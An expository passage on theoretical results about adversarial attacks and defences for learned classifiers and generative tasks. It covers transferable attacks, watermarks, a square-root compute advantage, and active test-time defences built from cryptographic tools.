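These results define "efficient" as polynomial time for everyone, so they don't show how much more computing power one side needs than the other. Głuch and colleagues instead gave each side a circuit of a specific size. They also dropped the budget b, so the attacker may send any input, but the defender may flag suspicious ones. A successful attack must therefore cause errors and look natural.

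In their 2024 version, an *adversarial defence* trains a model f, gives it to the attacker and receives a batch of inputs in return. It must satisfy three conditions:

- **Correctness.** The error of f on natural inputs is at most ε.
- **Completeness.** The defender does not flag natural inputs.
- **Soundness.** For every attacker of the permitted size, either f is wrong on at most 7ε of the batch or the defender flags it.

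In a *transferable attack*, the attacker moves first, without seeing any model, and its inputs must fool every defender of the permitted size while looking natural to all of them. Głuch and colleagues proved that every learnable classification task has a defence, a transferable attack or a *watermark*. In a watermark, the person who trains a model plants hidden errors in it, so that anyone who copies the model can be identified when the copy repeats them.

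*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (by Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss) gives simple examples of the first two. In the example of a defence, the concept labels numbers below some threshold 0 and all others 1. The learner's labelled sample leaves it unsure only about numbers between the largest one labelled 0 and the smallest one labelled 1. The defender flags every input in that gap. Since f can be wrong only there, even an unbounded attacker cannot cause an error without being flagged. With ε and δ both 0.01, the defender flags at most 3 per cent of natural inputs.

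In one example of a transferable attack, each ordinary input contains a public encryption key, a bit and an encryption of that bit. The label is the bit that was encrypted, and a model can read it from the unencrypted copy. The attacker encrypts one random bit and writes another, chosen independently, next to it. The label is still the encrypted bit, but no efficient defender can guess it more than about half the time or notice that the two bits may differ.

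An attacker can even succeed with less computing power than the defender. In an example from Głuch and colleagues, the inputs are points on a circle, a line divides them into two classes, and half of the examples are encrypted. The encryption is *fully homomorphic*, so a program can compute on the data without decrypting it. The attacker learns roughly where the line is and sends encrypted points near its estimate, where errors are most likely. The defender cannot tell that these points are close to the line. If the attacker's estimate has an error of about 1 per cent and the defender's about 0.1 per cent, the attack raises the defender's error to about 5 per cent.

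### A quadratic advantage

The 2026 paper shows that watermarks can be dropped from the list of three, because every classification task that small enough circuits can learn has either a transferable attack of size about S that works against all defenders smaller than about √S, or a defence of size about S that works against all attackers smaller than about √S.

The square root comes from a two-player game between small attackers and small defenders. By the minimax theorem, each side has a best way to choose randomly among its circuits. A mixture of about √S circuits is known to be nearly as good. Since each has size about √S, one circuit of size about S can contain them all. Whichever side does well enough in the game can use its mixture as its attack or defence.

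The definition of a defence differs slightly in this paper. The defender publishes f and a rule R for flagging inputs, but keeps a private string that R uses. Correctness is as before, and each attacker must fail in at least one of two ways:

- **Robustness.** The model f answers the attacker's inputs mostly correctly.
- **Distinguishability.** The rule R flags the attacker's inputs at a noticeably different rate from natural ones.

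The guarantees are weak in absolute terms. If the task is learnable with ε = 0.01, the theorem gives either an attack that makes every smaller defender wrong at least 10 per cent of the time, or a defence. Under attack, the defence has an error below 25 per cent unless the flag rates differ by at least 0.005 percentage points. Detecting that difference by counting flags could take hundreds of millions of inputs. For the attack, the flag rates differ by less than one percentage point, while the 2024 argument would allow a difference of up to 80 points for an attack that causes the same error rate.

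### Computing after the attack

The defences so far fix their model before the attacker moves, and at test time the defender only runs f and R. An *active* defence can also run a new computation after it sees the input, draw fresh examples and give an answer other than f(x). Its test-time answers must be mostly correct on natural inputs, which is an additional condition also called completeness. Robustness then applies to these answers instead of to f.

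For classification, the extra freedom changes little, because the defender can build an ordinary defence from an active one. The defender includes the test-time computation in R and flags an input if the computed answer differs from f's. Two correct labels must agree, so at least one is wrong if they differ. This fails for *generative* tasks, such as writing a text, because two different answers to the same input can both be correct.

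*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* uses this difference to prove a separation in running time. For every S there is a generative task with these properties, ignoring polynomial factors in the input length and a small adjustment to the exponent:

- An active defence exists that uses about S steps for training and √S steps at test time, and it resists attackers of size about S.
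- No ordinary defence of size about S exists, even against attackers of size √S times the cost of running f once.

In this task, every input records a stage in a long computation that parallel processing cannot speed up. A correct answer to an input at stage ℓ is any valid record from stage ℓ + √ℓ or later. A learner that trains f with about S steps of work cannot have prepared answers much beyond stage S. The attacker starts at stage 1 and repeatedly feeds f's answers back to it. If S is 10^12, about two million rounds of correct answers are enough to reach stage S, so f must eventually fail. The attacker encrypts the input on which f failed and submits it. The encryption hides the stage, so the defender cannot flag the input as unusually advanced. An active defender can still answer it by continuing the computation from the submitted record for about a million more steps, without decrypting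 it.

The proof assumes three cryptographic tools. *Non-parallelising languages* supply the computation that has no shortcut. *Incrementally verifiable computation* attaches to each record a short proof that the record is genuine, and anyone who continues the computation can update this proof. *Identity-based fully homomorphic encryption* hides the stages and lets both sides compute on encrypted records, while the attacker can decrypt the answers to its own test inputs. A similar task, built with signatures and short zero-knowledge proofs, gives a separation in the number of examples instead of in running time.

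The running-time task also has no transferable attack of size about S, since the active defender can answer such attacks correctly using only its test-time computation. A generative task can therefore have neither an attack nor a defence when the stronger side has slightly less than a quadratic advantage.

Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss connect their result with experiments in which language models became harder to attack when they used more computation per query. The active defender in the proof never uses the trained model to answer, so it differs from a model that reasons for longer. The experimental evidence is also mixed. The paper cites 2022 tests by Croce and colleagues of several image classifiers that did extra computation at test time. Under attacks adapted to them, none was more robust than the static defences, and all of them took more computation to run.
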